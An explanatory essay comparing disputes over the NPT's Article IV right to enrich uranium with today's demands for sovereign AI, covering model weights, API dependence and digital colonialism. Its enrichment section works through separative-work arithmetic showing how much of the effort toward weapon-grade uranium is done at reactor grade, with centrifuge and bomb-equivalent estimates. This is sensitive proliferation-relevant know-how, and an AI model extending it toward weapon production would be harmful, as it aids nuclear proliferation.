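# Own capability or guaranteed access: what states have demanded, from NPT Article IV to sovereign AI

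## What enrichment, model weights and dependence mean

Own capability and guaranteed access are two ways for a state to benefit from a technology that other states developed first. A state with sovereign capability can produce and run the technology under its own control, so no foreign party can stop it. A state with dependent access uses the technology through a foreign supplier or government that can interrupt the supply or attach conditions to it. Governments have argued over the choice since the 1960s, at first about fuel for nuclear reactors and lately about artificial intelligence (AI). The effort to control computing power, models, data and skills for AI at home is called sovereign AI.

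In both fields, the dispute is mainly about one stage of production. Nuclear suppliers sell reactor fuel but are reluctant to see more countries build uranium enrichment plants. The leading American AI companies sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves.

### From ore to used fuel

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily and release the heat that a power station needs. *The nuclear fuel cycle* (2011), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, describes the stages of production. A mill crushes the mined ore and extracts yellowcake, a powder of uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. An enrichment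 plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas, to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. A fabrication plant turns the enriched gas back into a solid, bakes it into pellets and packs them into metal tubes. The fuel then spends three to six years in the reactor. The used fuel is about 96 percent uranium, 3 percent waste and 1 percent plutonium, an element that forms while the reactor runs. Some countries reprocess used fuel, chemically separating the plutonium and leftover uranium for reuse.

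A state that buys only the last product in this chain holds metal assemblies that fit its own type of reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, an industry account, describes uranium as interchangeable through enrichment, but fabricated fuel as made to a very specific design. A customer who loses a supplier can therefore replace enriched uranium more easily than finished fuel.

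### Reactor fuel and bomb material from the same machines

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The spin drives the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a cascade, where each one passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Running the same process for longer produces weapon material, which is about 90 percent uranium-235.

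Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU), which depend on the concentrations going in and coming out, not on the type of machine. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), gives an example that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. Producing a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent takes 7.29 SWU, while producing a kilogram at 93 percent, a level that suits weapon designers, takes 202.

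Those two figures make bomb material look almost 28 times harder to produce. But a kilogram of bomb material contains the uranium-235 from many kilograms of reactor fuel. The quantities follow from counting the uranium-235 that enters and leaves the plant:

feed ÷ product = (product share − waste share) ÷ (feed share − waste share)

For one kilogram at 93 percent, this gives 232 kilograms of natural uranium, or 19.7 kilograms of uranium already at 5 percent. Making those 19.7 kilograms took about 143.6 SWU, at 7.29 SWU per kilogram. Enriching them to 93 percent takes another 58 SWU. So 71 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade, because enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and at 5 percent the plant has already reduced 232 kilograms of material to less than 20.

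The exact fraction depends on the grade of the fuel. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group that the agency's director general commissioned, puts it at six-tenths for fuel enriched to 3.5 percent and nine-tenths for the 20 percent uranium that research reactors use. According to the report, the centrifuges needed to make enough material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized office conference room.

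Fuelling a power reactor takes far more enrichment capacity than making a bomb. By Holdren's figures, a large reactor consumes about 20,000 kilograms of 5 percent enriched fuel a year, which takes about 146,000 separative work units (SWU) and 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb with 50 kilograms of 93 percent enriched uranium takes about 10,000 SWU. A plant that fuels one such reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 of these bombs a year, or about 30 of the more efficient implosion type.

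The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, notes in *Uranium Enrichment* that weapon uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to enrich it to at least 90 percent. This is consistent with the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, which says that fuel and weapon plants use the same machines but connect them differently. A fuel plant is therefore not set up to make weapon uranium, but the IAEA expert group estimated that the operators of an existing plant might need as little as a few months to produce material for a first weapon if nobody restrained them. Reprocessing raises a similar worry, since the plutonium it yields can be used in reactors or weapons.

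### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) is a bargain between states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and states that had not. The states without weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The states with weapons promise not to hand them over or help others make them, and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In exchange, every party keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it.

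Article IV, the last part of the bargain, affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination". They must exercise this right in conformity with Articles I and II, the promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and governments have long disagreed about whether the right covers it.

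Safeguards do not remove the suppliers' worry, because a party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state could build an enrichment plant under inspection, withdraw, and then use the plant for military purposes. Suppliers have therefore repeatedly offered to provide fuel on condition that the customer goes without an enrichment plant of its own.

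### From chips to answers

AI also has a chain of production, which begins with specialised chips. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American companies design most of the advanced chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, and the chips and data centres together are called compute. Developers use compute to train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. It also takes compute, but far less for one answer than for training the model.

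The weights are a computer file that holds most of the value of the chain. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might handle AI threats, includes theft of weights among its scenarios for this reason. The file is the product of all the compute, data and research that went into training, and in some cases whoever obtains it can use the full model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

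Most customers never receive the model's weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the company's servers that lets them send requests and receive answers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such an interface as exposing a model's behaviour but not its weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. A state can enter the chain at several points, and what it holds differs a good deal between them.

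| What the state has | What it can do by itself | What others still control |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a foreign AI company | Nothing, once the company closes the account | The model, its updates, its terms of use and the servers |
| Weights, on rented foreign servers | Adapt the model and move the file to another host | The machines it runs on |
| Weights, in its own data centre | Run and adapt the model for as long as the machines last | Replacement chips and newer models |
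| Its own compute, data and staff for training | Make the next model | Replacement chips |
| Its own chip design and manufacture | Replace its machines | Minerals and other inputs from abroad |

The cost rises steeply from the top of the table to the bottom. Even the last row falls short of complete independence. Singh and Sengupta observe that the United States, which leads the field, gets critical minerals for chips from partners overseas.

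### Four complaints against dependence

Most of the reasons states give for refusing dependent access come down to four complaints: the supplier can cut off access, it can attach conditions, the user can miss what it would learn by making the technology itself, and the user can have lower standing than the supplier. The IAEA expert group also listed the hope of selling enrichment abroad at a profit. It noted that a few states had sought nuclear technology to have the option of building a bomb, and a supply contract cannot meet that aim.

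The simplest complaint is that a supplier can cut off a customer that has no other source. The expert group acknowledged that a state with enrichment plants might stop deliveries to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to weapons. In principle, a better contract could solve this by naming back-up suppliers, setting aside a reserve and letting a neutral body decide when to release it. But the group noted that if the reserve consists of promises from existing suppliers, the material stays in the countries that worried customers trust least.

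Conditions are harder to remove. Nuclear suppliers often hold prior consent rights, which let them approve or forbid certain uses of what they have sold. A contract can limit the grounds for refusing consent to a short list, and the expert group wanted compliance with safeguards to be the main one, with the IAEA's opinion decisive. The group also expected governments to be slow to give up these rights. A guarantee of supply eases the fear of cut-off but is likely to add a large condition. The group thought that states wanting an IAEA guarantee would probably have to renounce their own enrichment and reprocessing.

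The complaint about lost learning applies even when access is reliable, because a state can use a technology for years without learning to produce it. EURODIF, a uranium enrichment consortium with a single plant in France, illustrates the problem. Its foreign partners owned shares and received fuel, but only France held the sensitive technology. The expert group observed that when the plant's method became outdated and the consortium had to choose a new one, the partners could not examine the technical risks in detail and had to rely on France's confidential assessment. A contract can add training courses, or even a share in operating the plant, but it then begins to transfer the capability, which access contracts are meant to avoid.

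Contracts do least to address the complaint about lower standing. Even with reliable service at a generous price, a state with guaranteed access still needs permission from states that have their own capability. The expert group listed national prestige as one motive for building enrichment plants, separate from the worries that a supply assurance would address. For prestige, it suggested further inducements, not necessarily nuclear ones. Trade benefits or security guarantees might persuade a government to drop the complaint by compensating it for its lower standing, but they would not raise that standing.

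So a better access contract could in principle prevent a state from being cut off and reduce the conditions attached to its access. It could do little about lost learning without ceasing to be an access contract, and very little about the state's standing.

### Fuel runs out and weights do not

Uranium differs from AI in one large respect, which is that a reactor uses up its fuel. Operators replace about a third of the core every 12 to 24 months, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle*, and a large reactor needs about 27 tonnes a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. A reactor can keep running for a time after a supplier stops deliveries, and the customer can store spare fuel. But the customer eventually needs more, so the supplier has leverage again at every refuelling.

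Copied weights keep working without the supplier. Running a model does not wear out the file, and another copy costs almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes trained weights as non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others, and as excludable, meaning that others can be denied access, but only until the weights leak. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, notes that developers cannot take back released models and that users can bypass the built-in safety measures by further training. A supplier therefore gives up its leverage over a model, and much of its control over misuse, when it delivers the weights.

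A state that uses AI through an API, on a company's servers, has no stock to draw on, so a cut-off can take effect within minutes. That makes it more vulnerable to a cut-off than a state that buys reactor fuel. A state that holds model weights and the machines to run them is much less vulnerable than either.

This affects how far nuclear proposals can be applied to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint project to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. It compares one way of sharing access to the model with a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations. The comparison is fair if the project keeps the weights and answers requests from its own servers, although customers could not stockpile access as power stations can stockpile fuel. The comparison fails if the project hands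 out the weights, because recipients could copy them, which a power station cannot do with fuel.

Holding weights does not end dependence either. The chips eventually need replacing, and the model falls behind newer ones. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates and links to outside services can bring foreign dependence back into a model that began as a national one. A state that downloads a model also misses what it would have learned by building one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that such a state acquires an artifact without the capacity to produce it.

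## Whether the NPT gives states a right to enrich uranium

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not mention enrichment. Governments that claim a right to enrich uranium derive it from the article's general wording, and governments that deny the right rely on the same article.

They also use the word "right" for three claims. The first is a freedom to enrich, which a state has because it has never promised not to. The second is a protected right, which would give other states a duty not to obstruct a peaceful enrichment plant. The third is a right to assistance, which would oblige states that have the technology to share it. A state that has only the freedom can lawfully enrich, but other governments may refuse to sell it centrifuges, or make trade depend on its giving up the plant. A state with a protected right could object to such pressure as a breach of the treaty.

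### The wording of Article IV

Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right". Lawyers call this a saving clause, because it preserves a right that already exists. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, reads it that way in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026) and traces the right to each state's sovereign control of its own resources. On this reading, a state is free to enrich unless the treaty takes that freedom away. The word "inalienable" suggests a right that a state cannot give up, but states do trade away its exercise, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009 when it agreed not to enrich.

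States hold the right "without discrimination". Romania thought the phrase too weak and proposed adding "on a basis of equality". According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, Canada's delegate replied that the two phrases meant the same thing, and Romania dropped the proposal. The phrase is awkward for anyone who accepts enrichment in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands but would forbid it to newcomers. One answer is that a state that has hidden nuclear work from inspectors is in a different position from one that has not, but this does not justify forbidding enrichment to a newcomer with a clean record.

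States must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article II forbids non-nuclear states to manufacture nuclear weapons, so whether it restricts enrichment depends on what counts as the start of manufacture. The right clearly does not cover a secret plant with a military purpose, and the dispute is over whether it covers an inspected plant that supplies power stations. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they said the right must also conform with Article III, which requires safeguards.

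In the second paragraph of Article IV, all parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part in it. Those in a position to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with regard for the needs of developing countries. The word "possible" leaves suppliers considerable discretion over how much they share. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that he expected parties to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might affect how much they cooperated.

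### What the negotiators asked for and left out

In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the negotiations in Geneva, presented identical drafts in August 1967. The drafts already contained the "inalienable right", but offered only an exchange of information. Industrial states were as worried as poorer ones. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, had told parliament that April that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on free peaceful use of nuclear energy.

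Shaker records what several governments then proposed.

| State | Proposal | Result in Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | A duty on parties able to help to contribute to peaceful uses elsewhere | Such parties "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Nigeria | An undertaking to facilitate exchange, in place of a right to take part in it | Both |
| Italy | A clause protecting the supply of nuclear materials and equipment | "Equipment" and "materials" added to the exchange, with no guarantee of supply |
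| Brazil | A right to develop nuclear explosives for civil uses | Not included |

Nigeria argued that a right to take part in an exchange meant little unless someone else was obliged to take part too. Italy, which had few energy sources of its own, wanted to be certain of its fuel supply at all times. Shaker adds that Italians remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War.

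As Shaker describes them, none of the four proposals mentions enrichment. The Mexican text, which survives in a U.S. State Department telegram, mentions no stage of the fuel cycle. Goodman reports, however, that several countries wanted the treaty to spell out rights to fuel-cycle technology and obligations to supply fuel, and that the negotiators deliberately left these out. The United States explained that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override existing laws or export policies or compel anyone to sell.

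The negotiators also left out a ban on enrichment. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, point out that Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued against letting non-nuclear states make nuclear fuel, because it would bring them too close to a bomb. Other delegates assured them that the matter would come up later, but it never did. According to Goodman, American negotiators told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Since the United States was one of the two main drafters, these statements are better evidence of what the text meant than the absence of an explicit right or ban.

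Two months after the treaty opened for signature, non-nuclear states held a conference in Geneva. Switzerland asked for access to advanced nuclear technology, including the secrets of uranium enrichment. Spain complained that keeping such information secret went against the spirit of Article IV. Both governments evidently doubted that the text already gave them a right to the technology.

### The broad reading and the narrow one

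The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, says in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) that the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy includes a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle". It also rejects any restriction on the exchange of equipment, material and information needed for peaceful uses. Brazil took a similar view in 2010, in a joint declaration with Iran and Turkey that expressly included enrichment in the right.

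In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026), Iran's ambassador asked this year's review conference to reaffirm an inherent right to a full national fuel cycle. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, justifies this right on the grounds that each state may define its own energy and fuel-cycle policy, including whether to develop the whole cycle. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner defends a broad reading in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He argues that peaceful use carries the same legal weight in the treaty as non-proliferation, and that the nuclear-weapon states have wrongly treated it as subordinate.

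The best textual argument for a right to enrich combines two articles. Article IV protects the "production" as well as the use of nuclear energy, in terms general enough that it need not list technologies. Article III lets suppliers provide non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment for the "production of special fissionable material" for peaceful purposes, if the material is under safeguards (treaty text reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010). The IAEA's statute defines that material to include enriched uranium, so the rule would make little sense if the recipients were forbidden to enrich.

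Those who read Article IV narrowly reply that a rule about how to sell equipment creates no duty to sell it. The saving clause governs only how "this Treaty" is interpreted, so it does not stop a government from imposing sanctions under its own laws or the UN from acting under its Charter. The New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former US official Christopher Ford, adds that the right in Article IV is to "nuclear energy", and that the drafters do not appear to have had rights to particular technologies in mind. On that view, a state with reactors and imported fuel already has what the article promises. But Article IV does not mention reactors either, so its silence on enrichment is weak evidence against a right to enrich.

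Sokolski and Squassoni's main argument is about the words "peaceful purposes". They hold that inspectors cannot detect a diversion from a fuel plant early enough to prevent a bomb, so states should stop treating fuel-making as a safe peaceful activity. They cite the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, in which American experts concluded that inspections could never make national enrichment safe. In *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, Sokolski concludes that no more non-nuclear states should get help to enrich uranium.

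The technical worry is serious because much of the enrichment work for a bomb is done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade. But it is weaker as an interpretation of the treaty. *‘Making nuclear fuel’ under the NPT* (2025), a reply to Sokolski and Squassoni, objects that preventing bomb-making is only one of the treaty's several aims. The parties also chose inspections as their test of peaceful use rather than a list of banned technologies, and several of them have since enriched uranium for decades. This practice matters because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters consider how parties have applied a treaty and turn to its drafting history mainly to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

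A government can consistently accept that a state is free to enrich while denying that others must respect that choice, but American officials have not always kept these claims separate. Sokolski and Squassoni complain that senior members of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations publicly conceded a right to enrich. Yet Wendy Sherman, Obama's chief negotiator with Iran, told the Senate in 2013 that Article IV did not address enrichment at all. According to a UN transcript (2026), Britain told the 2026 conference that the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing, which is not a claim that the treaty forbids them.

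The evidence supports a freedom to enrich uranium under safeguards. It gives little support to a right to assistance with enrichment, which states requested but did not get. A right to enrich without obstruction by other states is the hardest of the three to judge. Article IV calls the right "inalienable", a strong word for something others may lawfully obstruct, but it does not explicitly require other states to leave enrichment alone.

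### What states have done since

Later texts moved towards the broad reading without quite adopting it. In 1978 the General Assembly's special session on disarmament agreed that each country's choices on peaceful nuclear energy should be respected without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies. The 2010 NPT review conference repeated the idea in its action plan. This is the closest the parties have come to agreeing by consensus on a protected right. But the wording does not mention enrichment, and "each country" includes suppliers, whose choices may include refusing to sell.

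Suppliers have made such refusals systematic. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls, had long asked members for restraint in selling enrichment technology, and in 2011 it adopted specific conditions. A buyer must belong to the NPT, comply fully with it, and not be named in an IAEA report of a safeguards breach that the agency's board is considering. It must also have export controls and meet standards of safety and physical protection. Suppliers should require the buyer to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, although a regional inspection arrangement can substitute for the time being. That exception suited Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other.

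Each supplier may still refuse a buyer that meets every condition. For established enrichment methods, the guidelines also call for suppliers to provide equipment on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. The buyer could then own a working plant but learn little about how to build another. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they are hard to reconcile with a right to assistance. *NPT Article IV*, from the New Paradigms Forum, presents the official American view that export controls and limits on the spread of enrichment are fully consistent with Article IV.

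Suppliers have been more generous with other kinds of nuclear help. According to Goodman, the IAEA's yearly spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, a rise about 50 percent greater than inflation and growth in population and membership would explain. The money goes to uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. This is good evidence that the bargain works for states that want those benefits, but it is irrelevant to a state that wants to make its own fuel.

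The Security Council went further in the case of Iran, after the IAEA had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, and in December it added sanctions. In both resolutions it also recalled the rights of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy. The Council could act without finding that the treaty prohibited enrichment, because the UN Charter lets it impose binding measures to maintain peace, and obligations under the Charter override those under other treaties. Its demands therefore show that a state can temporarily lose the freedom to enrich, but not that other states never had it.

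### The failed conference of 2026

The parties met again in New York in April and May 2026 and, for the third review conference in a row, failed to agree on a substantive outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that one major obstacle was a statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward for a decision because he saw no consensus.

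The disputed sentence concerned weapons, which Article II already forbids Iran to acquire. Adopting it would not have settled whether the treaty gives states a right to enrich uranium. Sokolski reports that the American representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary" at the conference. His prepared text, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026), does not contain the word and offers help with civil nuclear power to "responsible NPT States".

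The treaty's legal obligations continue, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The 2010 language on fuel-cycle choices also remains the latest that the parties have agreed, but they lost a chance to reaffirm it, and the next conference is not until 2031. Elbahtimy (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that such failures matter because a treaty depends on its members' continued political acceptance as well as on its text. Both sides of the enrichment dispute have reason to worry about this, since each relies on Article IV and neither can now get its reading endorsed.

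### UN texts on artificial intelligence

No global treaty contains an equivalent of Article IV for AI. The closest texts are three that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. The American-sponsored resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, adopted in March, calls on states to help developing countries gain equitable access to the benefits of AI. The Chinese-sponsored resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, adopted in July, urges more help with skills and infrastructure and calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. Both resolutions apply only to non-military AI.

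The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September as part of its Pact for the Future, comes closer to what advocates of sovereign AI want. In it, governments commit to partnerships that increase access to open models, training data and compute, and that help countries train models rather than only use finished products. Article IV is less direct about the means of making nuclear fuel. But the compact is a political commitment, and on funding, governments ask the UN Secretary-General to develop voluntary options.

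General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a government that blocks exports of AI chips, or a company that keeps its model weights to itself, breaks no legal duty under any of the three. No global treaty forbids a state to train its own models, so it does not need a resolution to allow it, but it has no right to the chips. Non-nuclear states can at least argue that they renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for cooperation. States without advanced AI have made no comparable exchange, so they cannot accuse a supplier that turns them down of breaking a promise.

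## The case that dependence is itself the harm

Some critics of dependence would object even to a supplier that never cut anyone off and always charged a fair price. They argue that a country that relies on foreign technology lets outsiders decide what to build, and its own people never learn to build it. Reliable supply can make this worse, because it leaves the customer little reason to develop an alternative, and every year without one makes leaving more expensive. On this view, guaranteed access competes with sovereign capability rather than leading to it.

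### Older versions of the argument

The economic part of the argument comes from Latin America. Around 1950 Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, argued that countries exporting raw materials had to sell more and more of them to buy the same amount of manufactured goods. In the 1960s and 1970s other Latin American writers, many of them Marxists, built this into dependency theory. They held that poor countries were poor because of their place in the world economy, as sellers of cheap goods and buyers of advanced ones, and that more trade on the same terms would keep them there. Rafael Grohmann, who studies digital labour in Latin America, told the AI Now Institute in 2026 that the theory also covered technology, and that a country that depended on richer ones for a technology was not sovereign in that area. Brazil and Argentina acted on similar ideas when they pursued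 their own nuclear technology.

Developing countries also made a legal claim. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, which they must use for national development and the well-being of their people. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts how governments used this principle to contest foreign companies' rights to exploit their resources. In the 1970s they widened the demand, calling for a New International Information Order that would end the industrial countries' dominance of telephone lines, undersea cables and news services, as the historian Quinn Slobodian describes in *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter).

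In the nuclear version of this argument, the harm is inferior rank, and critics call the NPT's permanent division of states into two classes "nuclear apartheid". India, which never joined the treaty, tested weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, objecting to a rule that let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. In 2005 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, extended the charge to peaceful technology, telling the UN General Assembly that powerful states were imposing nuclear apartheid by restricting access to it.

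The charge of nuclear apartheid fits weapons better than fuel, since the NPT does not divide states into classes for enrichment. Of the four complaints against dependence, it mainly expresses the one about lower standing. Equality would answer that complaint, and no state would need a new national plant to achieve it. The weapon states could disarm, or every state could place its enrichment plants under international control.

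### Digital colonialism as an argument

In *Digital colonialism*, the sociologist Michael Kwet defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He argues that a few companies, mostly American, own the software, hardware and networks on which other countries' computing runs. Free software once offered a way out, because its licences let anyone study, change and share a program, but those freedoms are of little use when the program runs on a company's cloud servers. Ownership is also self-reinforcing, because the company with the most data builds the best service, which attracts more users and more data. Kwet concludes that poorer countries are in a state of "permanent dependency".

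Whoever owns the machines can switch them off or set terms for their use, so ownership gives grounds for the complaints about cut-off and conditions. Open-weight models have weakened this argument a little since Kwet wrote, but the machines needed to run them still come from the same few companies.

Kwet's account of South African schools supports the complaint about lost learning. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. Pupils who grow up with those products may keep using them as developers. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) cites the lawyer Renata Avila's view that students should learn to make their own tools. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dependency" for a similar pattern in computer science teaching, where outsiders treat local expertise as derivative and people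 in poorer countries as users of innovation rather than producers.

In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies which turn daily life into data for profit are seizing a resource, as colonial powers once seized land. They mean this literally, as they believe colonialism has entered a new phase, with one centre in the West and another in China.

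Their premise partly supports the complaint about conditions, because users have to hand over data to use a service. It also supports the complaint about standing, because a few companies assume that the world's data is theirs to collect. But the core of the premise, that companies take something valuable and return too little, is a fifth complaint. National ownership would not settle it, because a domestic company could collect the same data on the same terms. Couldry and Mejias find data colonialism in rich countries as well as poor ones, and in *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) they apply the idea to the American government.

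Writers on labour ask who does which job in AI development. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) cites Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material for OpenAI's language models at minimal wages. Yew and colleagues report that Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to model developers, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a language of southern India. Scale also shut entire countries out of its labelling platform overnight without explanation. Local wage levels may explain part of the pay gap, so the figures alone do not prove unfairness. The division of labour matters more than pay to the complaint about lost learning, because a country that only labels data learns little about how to build a model.

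The remaining premise concerns language and values. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) attributes the "low-resource" status of many African languages to Western institutions' failure to invest in the digital infrastructure those languages needed. Companies then build tools from the data these communities do have and sell the tools back to them. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao quotes the two heads of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand: "They took our land and then tried to sell it back to us." They believe the same is now happening with data.

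Much of this work draws on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used "coloniality" for inequalities in wealth, culture and knowledge that outlived colonial rule. Sabelo Mhlambi has proposed that AI governance draw on ubuntu, an African idea of community, as well as on Western philosophy. Richer countries have similar worries. According to Yew and colleagues, South Korean efforts to build national models began after GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. A foreign supplier could improve its model's Telugu or change its answer about Dokdo, but the customer would have to ask. The premise about language and values therefore supports the complaint about standing even when the supplier agrees to the change.

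### What governments asked for in 2026

Several leaders made this argument at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, three months after a US order led to the withdrawal of two American AI models. IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) quotes Philip Davis, prime minister of the Bahamas, as saying, "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags." Saint Lucia's prime minister, Philip J. Pierre, warned of a hierarchy in which a few companies and powerful states control systems that everyone else uses.

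Most of the speakers wanted less than sovereign capability. Bangladesh called for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Maldives wanted a voice in making the rules. Tonga said it did not have to lead every technological race, but wanted control over its national data. Of these demands, only technology transfer and skills would help a country build its own AI. So a government that speaks of colonialism may still accept a good access agreement that includes a say in the rules and control over its data.

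ProPublica reported in a July 2026 story on Techdirt's *digital sovereignty* page that the United States had made health aid to Uganda conditional on access to the data of millions of Ugandans. Uganda agreed because refusing would probably have cost it more than a billion dollars for fighting HIV, malaria and other diseases. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, called the choice "the essence of digital colonialism". Officials in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the first US offers. Uganda's agreement concerned medicine rather than AI, but it is strong evidence that a government will use another country's dependence to obtain data.

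*Data was never free*, from the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), argues that wealthy countries also write the rules. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel technology companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world. ACTS says African countries were not included when wealthy states designed the international framework for taxing digital business.

### Sovereignty sold as a service

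The demand for independence has created a market. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, has told governments since 2023 that every country needs sovereign AI. Carew reports in *Rethinking digital sovereignty in the AI era* (2026) that Microsoft held a Sovereignty Summit in Cape Town in June 2026. Kwet accuses the same company of trying to keep free software out of African ministries and schools. Grohmann describes such companies as selling sovereignty as a service. The company puts a data centre in the country and tells the government that the country is now sovereign, but the company still owns the data centre.

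Yew and colleagues compare this trade with the business of American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalisation. They analysed posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025, material from cloud companies and model developers, and histories of the oil companies. Aramco, then an American company in Saudi Arabia, hired historians and political scientists to present its business as a partnership in building the nation. Nvidia uses similar language about partnership and national leadership. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes with royalty formulas, which kept the argument on technical matters and away from British control of the oil. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in the encryption and data controls that cloud companies now market as sovereignty.

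After governments took over their oil, they still needed foreign experts, because foreign companies had trained local staff to run machinery but had kept engineering and research elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see the same risk in training programmes that teach developers to use one supplier's tools. Nvidia's NeMo software for building models, for example, is open source, but using it in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. They suggest measuring how much technology a supplier transfers, much as Aramco, after nationalisation, began scoring its suppliers on local training, research and pay.

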